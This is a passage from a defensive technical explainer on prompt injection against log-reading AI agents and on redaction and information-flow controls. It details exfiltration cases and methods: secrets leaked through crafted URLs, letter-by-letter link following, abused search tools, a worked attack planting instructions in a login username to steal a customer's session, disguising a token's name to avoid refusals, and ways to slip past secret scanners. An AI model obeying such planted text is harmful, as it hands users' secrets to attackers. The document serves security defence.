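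A company may believe it has switched such a tool off when it hasn't. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including the ticket system Jira. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, from August 2026, shows Rovo sending data from tickets and documents to an attacker's site by including it in a web address, even though the organisation had disabled web search. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens search results. A user who reopened the chat later saw ordinary suggestions about tickets and no sign of the request. When PromptArmor published, Atlassian had known about the flaw for more than two months and had not fixed it.

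The demonstration closest to the full five-premise chain comes from Zenity Labs. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a company whose support emails automatically became Jira tickets. Zenity's researchers sent an email with instructions disguised as an error value. When a developer asked the agent, Cursor, to look at the ticket, it searched the company's code for a login token and, at least some of the time, sent the token out in a web address. The instructions used an innocent name for the token because models often refuse to steal keys.

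Cursor can do much more than read, but in this attack it only read a ticket, searched some files and requested a page. A read-only agent with equivalent tools could do the same. The attack did not involve logs, however, since the token came from source code and the planted text came from a ticket.

#### Leaking a secret one character at a time

Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of leak in its Claude chat product with a fixed rule. Claude could fetch only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in search results or earlier pages, so it couldn't build an address out of private data. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got round the rule. Text on Paul's website instructed Claude to find its user's profile by following links letter by letter. Each page had one link per letter, and the rule allowed Claude to open any of them. The order in which Claude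 opened them spelled out the user's name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had fetched.

The same method would work for a secret. Many session identifiers are strings of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values. A site that offered 16 links on every page, one for each value, could collect the whole identifier in 32 requests. That many requests in a row would stand out in a record of the agent's tool calls, but someone would have to look at the record before the session ended.

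### Tickets and chat messages

Outsiders can read some tickets directly. Many software projects make their tickets public, and support systems often show them to customers. Willison gives the example of an attack on GitHub's official MCP server, in which an agent read a public ticket from an attacker, looked into private code, and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

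Messages that stay inside a company can also leak secrets through the programs that display them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. The user already had access to everything the agent did, but the emails could contain images from other websites, which made the user's mail program send data out when the user opened the email. That data could include secrets such as links for downloading the user's files without logging in.

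Many chat programs automatically fetch linked pages to show a preview. If an agent posts a link to an attacker's server with a secret in the URL, the preview request may send the secret to the attacker before anyone clicks.

### Calls to other tools

Even a search tool can send data directly to an attacker. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram found that the search tool in Notion's agent accepted web addresses as well as search terms (Willison, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). A PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect a list of clients and their revenue, add it to a web address, and "search" for that address. This sent the list to the attacker's server.

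A log agent might look up an unfamiliar error message in a search engine or a supplier's documentation. If the message contains a password, the search engine receives it. This can happen without planted text, but then an attacker gets the password only if they can see the search engine's records. The attack on Notion worked because the tool would contact a server the attacker chose.

### From a login error to a stolen session

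In the invented shop, a customer called Anna logs in, and the program then fails to load her basket. It writes an error entry that includes her session identifier. Less than a minute later, an outsider types planted text into the username box of the login form. The log now contains these lines:

```
2026-10-14 09:31:07 ERROR basket not loaded after login user=anna session=EXAMPLE-7f3a
2026-10-14 09:31:52 ERROR login failed user="[planted text]"
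```

The planted text looks like a troubleshooting note. It leads the model to recommend a help page on the outsider's website and to add a session identifier from a nearby log entry to the page's address. The outsider can't see the log and doesn't know of Anna, but the attack works with any customer's identifier.

| What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The shop's program logs Anna's session identifier. | Nobody has removed identifiers from this error message (premise 1). |
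| The program logs the outsider's text as a failed username. | The login program records whatever the visitor typed (premise 3). |
| At 09:40 an engineer asks the agent about login errors, and the agent searches the last half hour for "login". | The agent may read this log (premise 2), and one search returns both entries (premise 3). |
| The model writes an answer with a link labelled "Login troubleshooting guide". The hidden address ends in `?ref=EXAMPLE-7f3a`. | The model follows the planted text (premise 4). |
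| The engineer clicks the link. | The display program makes links clickable, and the engineer trusts the answer (premise 5). |
| The engineer's browser requests the page, and the outsider's server logs the address. | The company's network allows the connection (premise 5). |
| The outsider puts the identifier into a browser and opens the shop's website as Anna. | Anna's session is still open, and the shop does not tie it to her device (premise 1). |

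After a single log search by the agent, the outsider can change Anna's delivery address and perhaps order goods with her saved card.

If the outsider's attack fails, it will probably be because the model doesn't obey the instructions or the engineer doesn't click the link. Using an image instead of a link would remove the need for a click. If the agent had a web-fetching tool, it could send the session identifier during its investigation, before the engineer had read anything. But if the display program showed links as plain text, as Google's now does in log summaries, the engineer would see an unfamiliar web address with a session identifier at the end.

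### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a shorter version of the same argument. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Private data corresponds to premises 1 and 2, untrusted content to premise 3, and external communication to premise 5. Premise 4 has no counterpart because Willison assumes that models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from anyone else's. Willison therefore advises removing one of the three conditions completely, and thinks external communication is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing web requests, but does nothing to keep planted text out.

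Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design rule. Meta gives each property a letter:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three. If it needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed the words "change state" because they cover attacks that damage something without stealing data. Tenet's Cloudflare attack, which redirected a company's web traffic, is one example.

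An agent that reads a public website's logs processes untrusted input and has access to sensitive data, so it shouldn't also be able to change state or communicate externally. Read-only access prevents it from changing state, but it may still be able to communicate externally.

Meta allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. The agent could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose web access when it opens internal systems. This would work poorly for a log agent, because engineers usually learn which error message to look up only after reading the log. The agent could still suggest a search for the engineer to run.

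#### Is the third condition still needed?

Willison's assumption holds less well for newer models. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code in "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow the agent's actions. None of the testers' 720 attempts to plant instructions, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if a project's instructions described it as a normal part of running the tests.

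Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, or somewhat higher because the testers reused each scenario. An outsider can plant text in a website's log far more than 720 times, so removing the output channel is worthwhile even for a company that uses the newest models.

Human approval looks like a poor substitute. In the same article, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve or refuse one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, so it had an interest in this result, but Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. An engineer shown a link to a troubleshooting guide during an outage would probably not do much better than the testers.

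### Whether an agent with no outside channel is safe

Suppose the shop removes every channel it can find, so that the agent runs on the company's own machines, has no web tool, opens no tickets, and shows its answers as plain text. The attack on Anna's session then fails because the identifier stays on the engineer's screen. An outsider could still plant text that makes the report misleading, a risk that Meta explicitly leaves outside its rule.

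The engineer can still leak the secret by hand. People paste an agent's answers into emails to customers, support cases and public bug reports, and Okta's customers sent the company working session tokens in much the same way. An outsider could encourage this by planting text that makes a fault look like a bug in open-source software whose maintainers ask for the surrounding log lines in a public ticket. This route is slow and unreliable, and a session identifier might expire before the ticket appears, but a database password could still work.

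An insider can get a secret without an outside channel. Suppose the agent posts its findings in a company chat channel with 300 members, of whom 20 may open the production logs. Any of the other 280 can read a secret that the agent quotes there. A dishonest employee could also get the agent to quote one by typing planted text into the shop's public login form from home and waiting for the next investigation. The shop could restrict the channel to the 20 people who may already read the logs, but then the support staff and managers who most need a plain summary of the fault would no longer get one.

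## Removing secrets before the agent reads the log

If a secret never reaches the agent, the agent can't leak it through a link, a ticket or a chat channel, no matter what planted text it has read. Software can redact a log entry (delete the secret or replace it with a placeholder) in the program that writes the entry, in the pipeline that collects it, or just before the model call. Redaction at any of these points would have prevented the theft of Anna's session if the software had recognised her session identifier as a secret. Recognising secrets is much harder than replacing them. For example, a detector may find every AWS key but no passwords.

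### Where redaction can happen

| Where | What it covers | Copies of the secret that remain |
|---|---|---|
| In the program | Entries from that program | None in the logs |
| In the collection pipeline | Entries from every program that sends its logs through the pipeline | The log file on the original machine, and anything the platform stored earlier |
| Just before the model call | Everything the agent's queries return, including old entries | The original log file, the log platform and its backups |

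Redacting secrets in the program that writes the log leaves the fewest copies of them. The developer can often see that a logging line mentions a cookie or a password, so software doesn't have to detect the secret. But every program needs its own masking code, and Yuan and colleagues found programs where that code was missing or let part of a secret through.

A filter in the pipeline covers many programs at once and works before logs are stored, when AWS advises customers to redact personal data. Grafana's *loki.secretfilter*, for example, checks the text of log lines but not their labels. Because scanning can use a lot of processing power, Grafana lets companies check only a sample of lines, so a 10% setting leaves 90% of them unchecked.

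Redacting just before the model call also works on entries that have been in the log for years. observability-mcp's *Log redaction* describes a tool that masks secrets in log query results sent to the agent, but not in those sent to an engineer's browser. Insiders with access to the log platform can therefore still find the secrets. The documentation of a similar tool, *Package redact* (2026), calls redaction "not a substitute for not logging secrets".

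This late redaction has another weakness, at least in theory, because the agent's searches still run on the original text. If planted text led the agent to search for `session=a`, then `session=b` and so on, the number of results would show which of these strings appear in the log, even with every identifier masked. Extending the search one character at a time would recover a 32-character hexadecimal identifier in at most 512 searches. That many near-identical searches would be conspicuous, but the redaction filter wouldn't stop them.

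Buyers also need to check whether a product redacts the request sent to the model or only the saved record of the agent's conversations. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes a layer for each, intended for companies that build their own agents. A company that redacted only the saved record would keep secrets out of traces like the ones Cursor lost, but would still send them to its model provider.

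### How software recognises a secret

Many services give their keys a fixed format, so software can find them by searching for text that fits the pattern. AWS access keys, for example, start with one of a few four-letter codes, such as AKIA. This works badly for secrets without a fixed format. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a pattern-based detector caught every AWS key and bearer token but missed every password. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that ordinary scanners also miss webhook URLs. Anyone who knows a webhook URL can use it to send data to a service, but it looks like any other web address.

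A pattern can also fail because of the character that follows the key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, put artificial keys into different surroundings and ran three scanners on them. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, missed six of the nine kinds of key it normally detects when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand came next. Web server logs are full of ampersands:

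```
GET /orders?key=[AWS key]&page=2 HTTP/1.1
GET /orders?page=2&key=[AWS key] HTTP/1.1
```

Gitleaks would miss the key in the first line and find it in the second, where a space follows it. Grafana's pipeline filter uses Gitleaks's patterns, so it may miss the key in the first line too, depending on the version. Patterns also produce false alarms. Another scanner in the test reported `redis://[[username]:[password]]@localhost:6379/0`, a template from a software manual, as a critical leak.

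Detectors can also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a long random key that mixes letters and digits can score above 4. The invented Kafka password `kettle-4471` scores 2.9, so a detector with a higher threshold misses it. Harmless random strings cause false alarms, such as the identifiers that engineers use to follow one request from program to program.

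To reduce these false alarms, Grafana suggests raising the threshold on one broad rule, to 4.0 in its example. But hexadecimal strings can't score above 4 because they use only 16 different characters, and a random 32-character one typically scores about 3.6. At that setting, the rule would miss session identifiers in one of their most common formats.

Redaction tools can also look for secrets by field name. *Redaction Processor* (2026), the manual for an add-on to OpenTelemetry's log collector, shows how to mask every field with "token" in its name, whatever its value. That would also mask `next_token`, which many services use to mark where the next page of results begins. Edge Delta, a monitoring company whose agents read logs, exempts such fields because masking them would break its agents' tools, as Asan (2026) explains in *What the Model Never Sees*.

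Name rules miss misspelled names, as in the Kafka case, and names that nobody put on the list. The names that Grafana's agent software looks for include PASSWORD, SECRET, TOKEN and KEY, but not SESSION. It would probably have let through `session=EXAMPLE-7f3a`, which gives access to Anna's account.

A model can also use the words around a value. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels each piece of a text as one of eight kinds of private information, including secrets, or as none of them. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on short artificial texts. The filter found 71% of secrets when a description such as "my password" came just before the secret, 42% when it came after, and 36% when there was none. Many log entries have no such description. The filter can also miss new key formats, and it sometimes redacts harmless hashes and sample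 passwords.

Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so log entries don't have to be sent to an outside model, which would disclose any secrets in them. Models are much slower than fixed rules, however. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a redaction tool whose rules process one step of an agent's work in about 14 millionths of a second, while its optional local model takes about three-quarters of a second.

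### How accurate the detectors are

Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of secret detectors on production logs. The closest tests measure precision (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items the detector finds).

| Test | Material | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Artificial keys of ten types, mixed with harmless text | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
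| Mishra | The same | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
| De Bourcy and colleagues | Secrets in program code | Privacy Filter | 75% | 97% |

Real secrets can be harder to find than artificial ones. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) ran nine scanners on 194 secrets from the code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers. The best scanner for source code found 36.6% of them, and the best one for live applications found 77.8%. All nine scanners missed 13.9% of the secrets, which only manual analysis found. Gorijala discloses a conflict of interest as a developer. Most of the secrets were for Microsoft's Azure cloud, so other organisations could get quite different results.

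TruffleHog's 60% partly results from how Mishra set up the test. The scanner looks for secrets that belong together, and it found AWS keys only when the matching second key was nearby. Mishra therefore considers the low figure unfair to TruffleHog. The figure may be realistic for logs, though, because an error message can easily contain one key without the other.

Simple detectors also miss secrets that are split up. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in artificial agent sessions. Replacing recognised secrets with labels still left 23.5% of the credentials exposed, because some were in pieces or embedded in other text. SlotGuard, which also tracks related fragments across a session, left none exposed.

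The best test on real logs covered sensitive data other than secrets. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labelled network addresses, file paths, usernames and similar items in 32,000 lines from 16 systems. It trained a model on 15 systems and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each system. Overall precision was 94.6% and recall 91.2%, but recall was only 49.9% on Mac logs. When trained on just 100 lines from the system under test, the model found 99.5% of the sensitive items.

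Aghili and colleagues also collected 41 patterns from research papers and three large companies. The patterns for network addresses ranged from nearly useless to quite good. One found nothing because it could match an address only if the line contained no other text.

A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a particular company's logs. The company can measure this by planting fake secrets in its own formats and counting how many reach the model.

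### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose the shop's agent reads one million log entries over a few months, one entry in 10,000 holds a secret, and redaction catches 95% of the secrets. These rates are invented, but 95% is better than most of the measured catch rates.

- Entries with a secret: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100
- Secrets removed: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Secrets that reach the model: 5

With the 77.8% recall of Gorijala's best scanner, 22 would reach it.

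The five secrets probably wouldn't be a random selection. In Mishra's comparison, each scanner found either every sample of a given type of key or none. The shop's detector might catch every AWS key but miss the same database password in five entries. An outsider can also study an open-source scanner's patterns and plant a request for entries in a form the scanner misses.

A filter can also mistake harmless text for secrets. Gitleaks reported 61 secrets, about one per 4,800 lines, in 292,527 lines of public code that Mishra assumed contained no live ones. At a similar rate, the shop's filter would wrongly alter about 200 entries, twice as many as contain a secret. The true rate could be much lower, since 49 of the 61 came from a project full of imitation secrets. *Argus* (2025) found 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular GitHub projects. When a scanner only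 reports its findings, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a redaction filter may remove the identifier that the agent needs to trace the fault.

### Letting the agent read less

If the agent read a tenth as many entries, it would on average receive half a secret instead of five. Engineers can limit its queries to the failing program and the minutes around the fault, and widen them only if the narrow search finds nothing. The log platform has to enforce these limits, because planted text can override the agent's instructions.

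Google Cloud's *Configure log views on a log bucket* describes how to define up to 30 views of a log store, each containing some of its logs. A company can then give the agent access to only one view. The shop could leave its login service out of the agent's view, but the agent would then be little help with login faults. Google Cloud's *Configure field-level access* describes how to hide individual fields from anyone without a special permission.

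Listing the fields to keep is safer than listing the fields to hide. OpenTelemetry's redaction add-on can delete every field that isn't on an approved list, so a misspelled or newly added field doesn't leak. The drawback is that it also deletes useful new fields until someone approves them.

None of this helps much when the secret is in the free text of an error message, which is where the shop's program wrote Anna's session identifier. Hiding the message would protect the identifier but also hide the main evidence of what went wrong.

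### What redaction hides from the agent

Xia and Park measured how much redaction can hurt an agent's work. They gave four models 200 artificial tasks, and the models completed between 93.5% and 100% of them with the original text. When generic labels replaced all the private values, every model's success rate fell to 2.5%. With labels that gave the type of each value, the rates were between 20.5% and 38.5%. With SlotGuard's replacements, which include fake secrets in the same format as the real ones, they were between 89.5% and 100%.

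Removing only secrets would hurt diagnosis less than these results suggest, because the redaction also covered file paths, and an agent can't open a file without its path. To diagnose most faults, an agent needs to know which password a program used but doesn't need to see the password itself. *Package redact* keeps the field name so that the agent can still report that a password changed.

Sometimes the agent needs a secret's value to diagnose a problem. If a login fails because someone pasted a password with a space at the end, a placeholder hides the space. Adding the password's length to the placeholder would help the agent notice, but also help anyone trying to guess the password.

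### Edge Delta's placeholders

Edge Delta redacts secrets just before each model call, in everything from the agent's instructions to the results of its tools. Its placeholders look like this:

```
[REDACTED:aws_access_key_id:a1b2c3d4]
```

The last eight characters of the placeholder are the start of the secret's SHA-256 hash, so the agent can tell that two entries contain the same key without seeing the key. Asan gives the example of an agent that finds one credential in both a deployment log and an error message. Among 10,000 different secrets, the chance that any two would share a placeholder is only about 1%.

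Edge Delta also leaves useful text around the secret. In a database connection string, it replaces the password but keeps the username and the name of the database server. It doesn't redact people's names, email addresses or network addresses, because engineers need them to work out who changed what and where.

#### Whether the hash can be reversed

Asan writes that eight characters of the hash "are not something you reverse", which is right for a random key. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible short hashes. A random 128-bit session identifier has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so about 2⁹⁶ identifiers share each short hash, and no one can tell from the hash alone which is the real one.

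A password that someone chose is much less safe, because an attacker can hash likely passwords and look for a match, as with any password hash in a log. A wrong password matches the eight characters with probability 1 in 2³², so for a list of 10 million common passwords the expected number of wrong matches is:

10,000,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.002

If the real password is on the list, the attacker will find it, almost certainly with no wrong matches. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds. A longer list produces more wrong matches, but 100 billion guesses would still give only about 23, few enough for the attacker to try one by one.

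The rest of the redacted connection string shows the attacker which username and server the password belongs to. Someone who stole the prompt from a model provider could therefore recover a weak database password, though they would still need a way to connect to the database.

Grafana has the same weakness as Edge Delta. Its pipeline filter can put a SHA-1 hash of the secret in its placeholders, and by default it leaves the first 20% of the secret visible. Honeycomb's *handle sensitive information* warns that attackers can look up SHA-1 hashes when the possible values are few or predictable.

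#### Adding a key

A keyed hash fixes this. The usual method, HMAC, combines the secret with a long random key before hashing:

placeholder = first eight characters of HMAC(key, secret)

With HMAC, the same secret still gives the same placeholder, so the agent can compare entries, but an attacker with a list of passwords can't check any of them without the key. *Redaction Processor* recommends HMAC for predictable values such as network addresses, and requires a key of at least 32 bytes for HMAC-SHA256. The company has to keep the key away from the agent and out of the logs.

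SlotGuard uses a new key for each session, which stops anyone from matching its identifiers across sessions. This would also stop Edge Delta's agent from detecting that two incidents a week apart involved the same credential, one of the uses Asan describes. A company that wants to match credentials across incidents has to keep the same key for longer.

Even if the placeholders are generated with a key, an outsider who can write to the log and see the agent's reports could slowly check guesses. They could submit `password=kettle-4471` in a search and see whether its placeholder matched the real password's.

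#### When a tool needs the real value

If an agent copies a placeholder into a tool call, the call will fail because the tool needs the real secret. Edge Delta accepts this and says that an agent should get a secret from the connected service when it needs one. SlotGuard instead restores the real value when a tool on the company's own systems needs it. This is convenient, but it is risky if the tool can fetch web pages, because planted text could lead the agent to put the placeholder into an attacker's web address. SlotGuard would have to leave the placeholder unchanged there.

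### When the redaction software breaks

Edge Delta's redaction fails open, meaning that data still passes through when the redaction breaks. If one pattern breaks, only that category of secret goes unprotected, but if the whole layer breaks, the prompt goes to the model unredacted. Asan argues that "a data-protection bug should degrade data protection", and that failing closed, which blocks the data instead, would turn every redaction bug into an outage of the agent, perhaps in the middle of an incident.

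If Edge Delta's software can't look up whether a customer has redaction switched on, it uses the last known answer for up to a day, so an outage elsewhere doesn't switch redaction off.

Grafana's pipeline filter also keeps the data by default. If scanning a line takes longer than a time limit the company has set, the filter removes any secrets it has found so far and passes the line on. Grafana's reason is that nobody can recover a dropped line, whereas someone can still find and deal with an exposed secret later.

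That argument is good in the pipeline but poor just before the model call, because the original entry is still in the log platform. Withholding it from the agent loses nothing permanently, since an engineer can still open it if needed. Once the entry has gone to the provider, the company can't get it back. All it can do is replace the secret, if it notices the leak, and some thieves in Moore's study tested stolen keys within hours.

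Outsiders may also be able to cause this failure by planting a log entry that crashes the whole redaction layer. A prompt can contain thousands of entries, so one planted entry would expose the secrets in all the others. Edge Delta's separate guards for each pattern make such a crash less likely. The release candidate of OWASP's 2025 top ten, a widely used list of web security weaknesses, included failing open in a new category, according to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*.

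Redaction software that fails closed can withhold only the entries it failed to check and give the agent each one's timestamp and the name of the program that wrote it, so the agent can keep working. If the software broke entirely, the agent would have to stop, and engineers would read the logs themselves until someone fixed the software. For a company whose logs contain live customer sessions, that delay usually does less harm than sending the sessions to a provider unredacted.

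## Tracking where log text came from

Redaction removes secrets from log entries but leaves planted instructions, which may lead the agent to a session identifier that the filter missed. To guard against this, a company can use software to record who wrote each piece of log text and to restrict what the agent does after it reads text from an untrusted source.

### Who delivered a text and who wrote it

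The provenance of a piece of data is a record of who wrote it and how it reached the agent. The system that delivers the data often didn't write it. When the fictional shop's agent searches for "login", the company's own log platform returns the results over an encrypted connection, but website visitors wrote some of the text in them. Software that trusts text because the log platform delivered it therefore also trusts text written by any visitor.

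Authentication doesn't solve this, because it establishes who somebody is, not whether an agent should follow their instructions. A customer who logs in with the right password has shown that the account is theirs, but the delivery note they then type into an order form is still text from an outsider.

A provenance label records where text came from, so unlike an injection filter's verdict, it doesn't depend on wording. The label is the same whether a visitor searches for "red kettle" or types a page of false advice, and an attacker can't change it by rephrasing. The drawback is that the agent's software must treat harmless searches as cautiously as attacks.

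### Two labels and a rule

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, using two labels for data. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label marks it as public or confidential. Every secret is confidential, as is other private data such as customers' addresses. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases the labels as the questions "what sources influenced this data?" and "who may observe this data?"

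When software merges two texts, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + confidential = confidential

A company can also use lists of people instead of two-way labels. Suppose Priya, Sam and Lee may read the login log, and Sam, Lee and Noor may read the payments log. Then only Sam and Lee may read a summary of both. To track integrity, the company lists the people who may have influenced the text, so the summary's list includes everyone who could write to either log.

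Once untrusted text has influenced a log agent's choices, the system can use the labels to stop the agent from sending confidential data to anyone who isn't already entitled to it, unless a person approves.

The rule refers to influence because an agent can act on a visitor's words without repeating any of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, makes the same point about unsafe behaviour in general. Software can't tell by inspecting a model which words affected its output, so the usual approach is to assume that everything in the context did.

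Costa and colleagues give two separate policies, and the rule allows any message that satisfies at least one of them. The first permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced it. The second permits a message only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. Enforcing both gives the strongest protection, but the first would stop a log agent from opening even a harmless ticket after it had read one visitor's search. The combined rule is looser, so an agent that has read only trusted text could still quote a password in a ticket that a customer can see. A company that wants to prevent such accidents needs to enforce the second policy on every message.

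### Labelling a log entry field by field

These are reasonable labels for the web server entry in which a visitor searched for a red kettle:

| Field | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Trusted, unless the server copied it from a header that the visitor can write | Confidential, because it may identify a person |
| Username | Untrusted until the login succeeds | Confidential |
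| Time, status code, size | Trusted | Public |
| Request line | Untrusted | Confidential, because web addresses can contain tokens |
| Referer | Untrusted | Confidential, for the same reason |
| User agent | Untrusted | Public |

Visitors have some control over the trusted fields too. Anyone can produce a 404 status code by requesting a page that doesn't exist. But they can choose only from a short list of numbers, so they can't insert an instruction.

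Manivannan and Alharthi built an investigation system around their division of cloud audit records into provider-derived and client-supplied fields. The system sets up a decoy storage area with tempting file names, which no employee has a reason to open, and an AI agent investigates anyone who accesses it. The system groups events by intruder using only provider-derived fields, such as the network address and access key, so intruders can't split their activity across several cases by changing their user agent.

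A decoy makes planted text more likely, because an intruder who suspects one can create files whose names are instructions to the defender's agent. Manivannan and Alharthi therefore want software to shorten client-supplied text, escape it, put markers around it and tell the model that it is data. They consider this a precondition for real use but did not build it. Their agent fully reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, but none of the ten included planted instructions, so the test did not measure resistance to them.

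In the attack on Anna's session, one search returned her session identifier, which is confidential, and the username from the outsider's failed login, which is untrusted, so the agent's context became both confidential and untrusted. The agent may still show its findings to the engineer, who is entitled to read the log, but it needs approval to put the identifier into a link to the outsider's website. The approval request would have to show the full web address, not just the link's label.

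### How agent designs enforce the rule

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, and offer six narrower designs. A log agent could use them as follows:

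| Pattern | How a log agent would work | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared queries, and the results go straight to the engineer | Nothing to the model, which never reads the results and so can't diagnose anything |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of queries before reading any entries | Distort the report, but not add a query |
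| Map-reduce | A separate model call puts each entry into a category, and ordinary software counts them | Get its own entry miscounted |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the entries | Distort the second model's answers |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Distort values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Almost everything, because the planted text is in the search results, not the request |

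#### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is the main example of the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short Python program.
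2. Special software, an interpreter, runs the program and stores each tool's results in variables. The planning model never reads them.
3. If the program needs to make sense of some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. Every value carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
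5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies and blocks calls that break them.

For the shop's login fault, the program might be:

```
entries = search_logs("login", minutes=30)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these errors", entries)
send_report(summary, to="on-call engineer")
```

The planted username may distort the summary, but it can't add a fourth line that sends the summary somewhere else, because the planning model finished writing the program before the log was searched.

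This suits log investigation poorly, because engineers usually choose their second query after reading the results of the first, and a CaMeL program has to include every possible next step in advance. The program can branch, for example by checking the database log if the first search finds timeouts, but the planning model can't add a new step when a search turns up something unexpected.

#### FIDES

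Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planning model work step by step. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's labels with those of the context. It shows the model any field that wouldn't make the context's labels more restrictive, and replaces the others with variable names. The model might receive Anna's entry and the outsider's like this:

```
09:31:07 ERROR basket not loaded after login user=#log_0.user session=#log_0.session
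09:31:52 ERROR login failed user=#log_1.user
```

This shows that a login worked and the basket then failed, which is most of the information the model needs. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the contents, it can open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and FIDES restricts later tool calls. Alternatively, it can query a quarantined model whose answer must be yes, no, or an item from a fixed list.

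A fixed-format answer carries little information. A yes or no is one bit, and a choice among eight types of fault is three. A company can decide that such an answer is too short to contain an instruction and let the agent act on it, even though it came from untrusted text.

By default, FIDES checks its policies just before tool calls and treats the answer to the user as harmless. The attack on Anna's session used a link in the answer, so the shop would also have to check answers, which the design allows.

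### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, and with them on, none. The ordinary agent also allowed none once it had labels and policy checks, so the checks provide the security. What FIDES adds is that the agent can still get more of its work done, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

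| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

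The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues dismissed them after reading the transcripts. The kinds of cases they dismissed include attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Excluding those is fair for a banking assistant, but a log agent's main output is text, so a false diagnosis is a failure.

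The tasks also differ from log investigations, where the right sequence of actions nearly always depends on what the agent finds. This was true of only 5% of the office tasks, compared with over 40% in banking and messaging. The tested version of FIDES left out the fixed-format answers, the feature that would help most with such investigations.

CaMeL lowers task success less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents carry out together. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so that benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues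 also switched off CaMeL's policies on who may read what. Their experiments therefore tested whether planted text can redirect an agent, not whether the tags keep confidential data from getting out.

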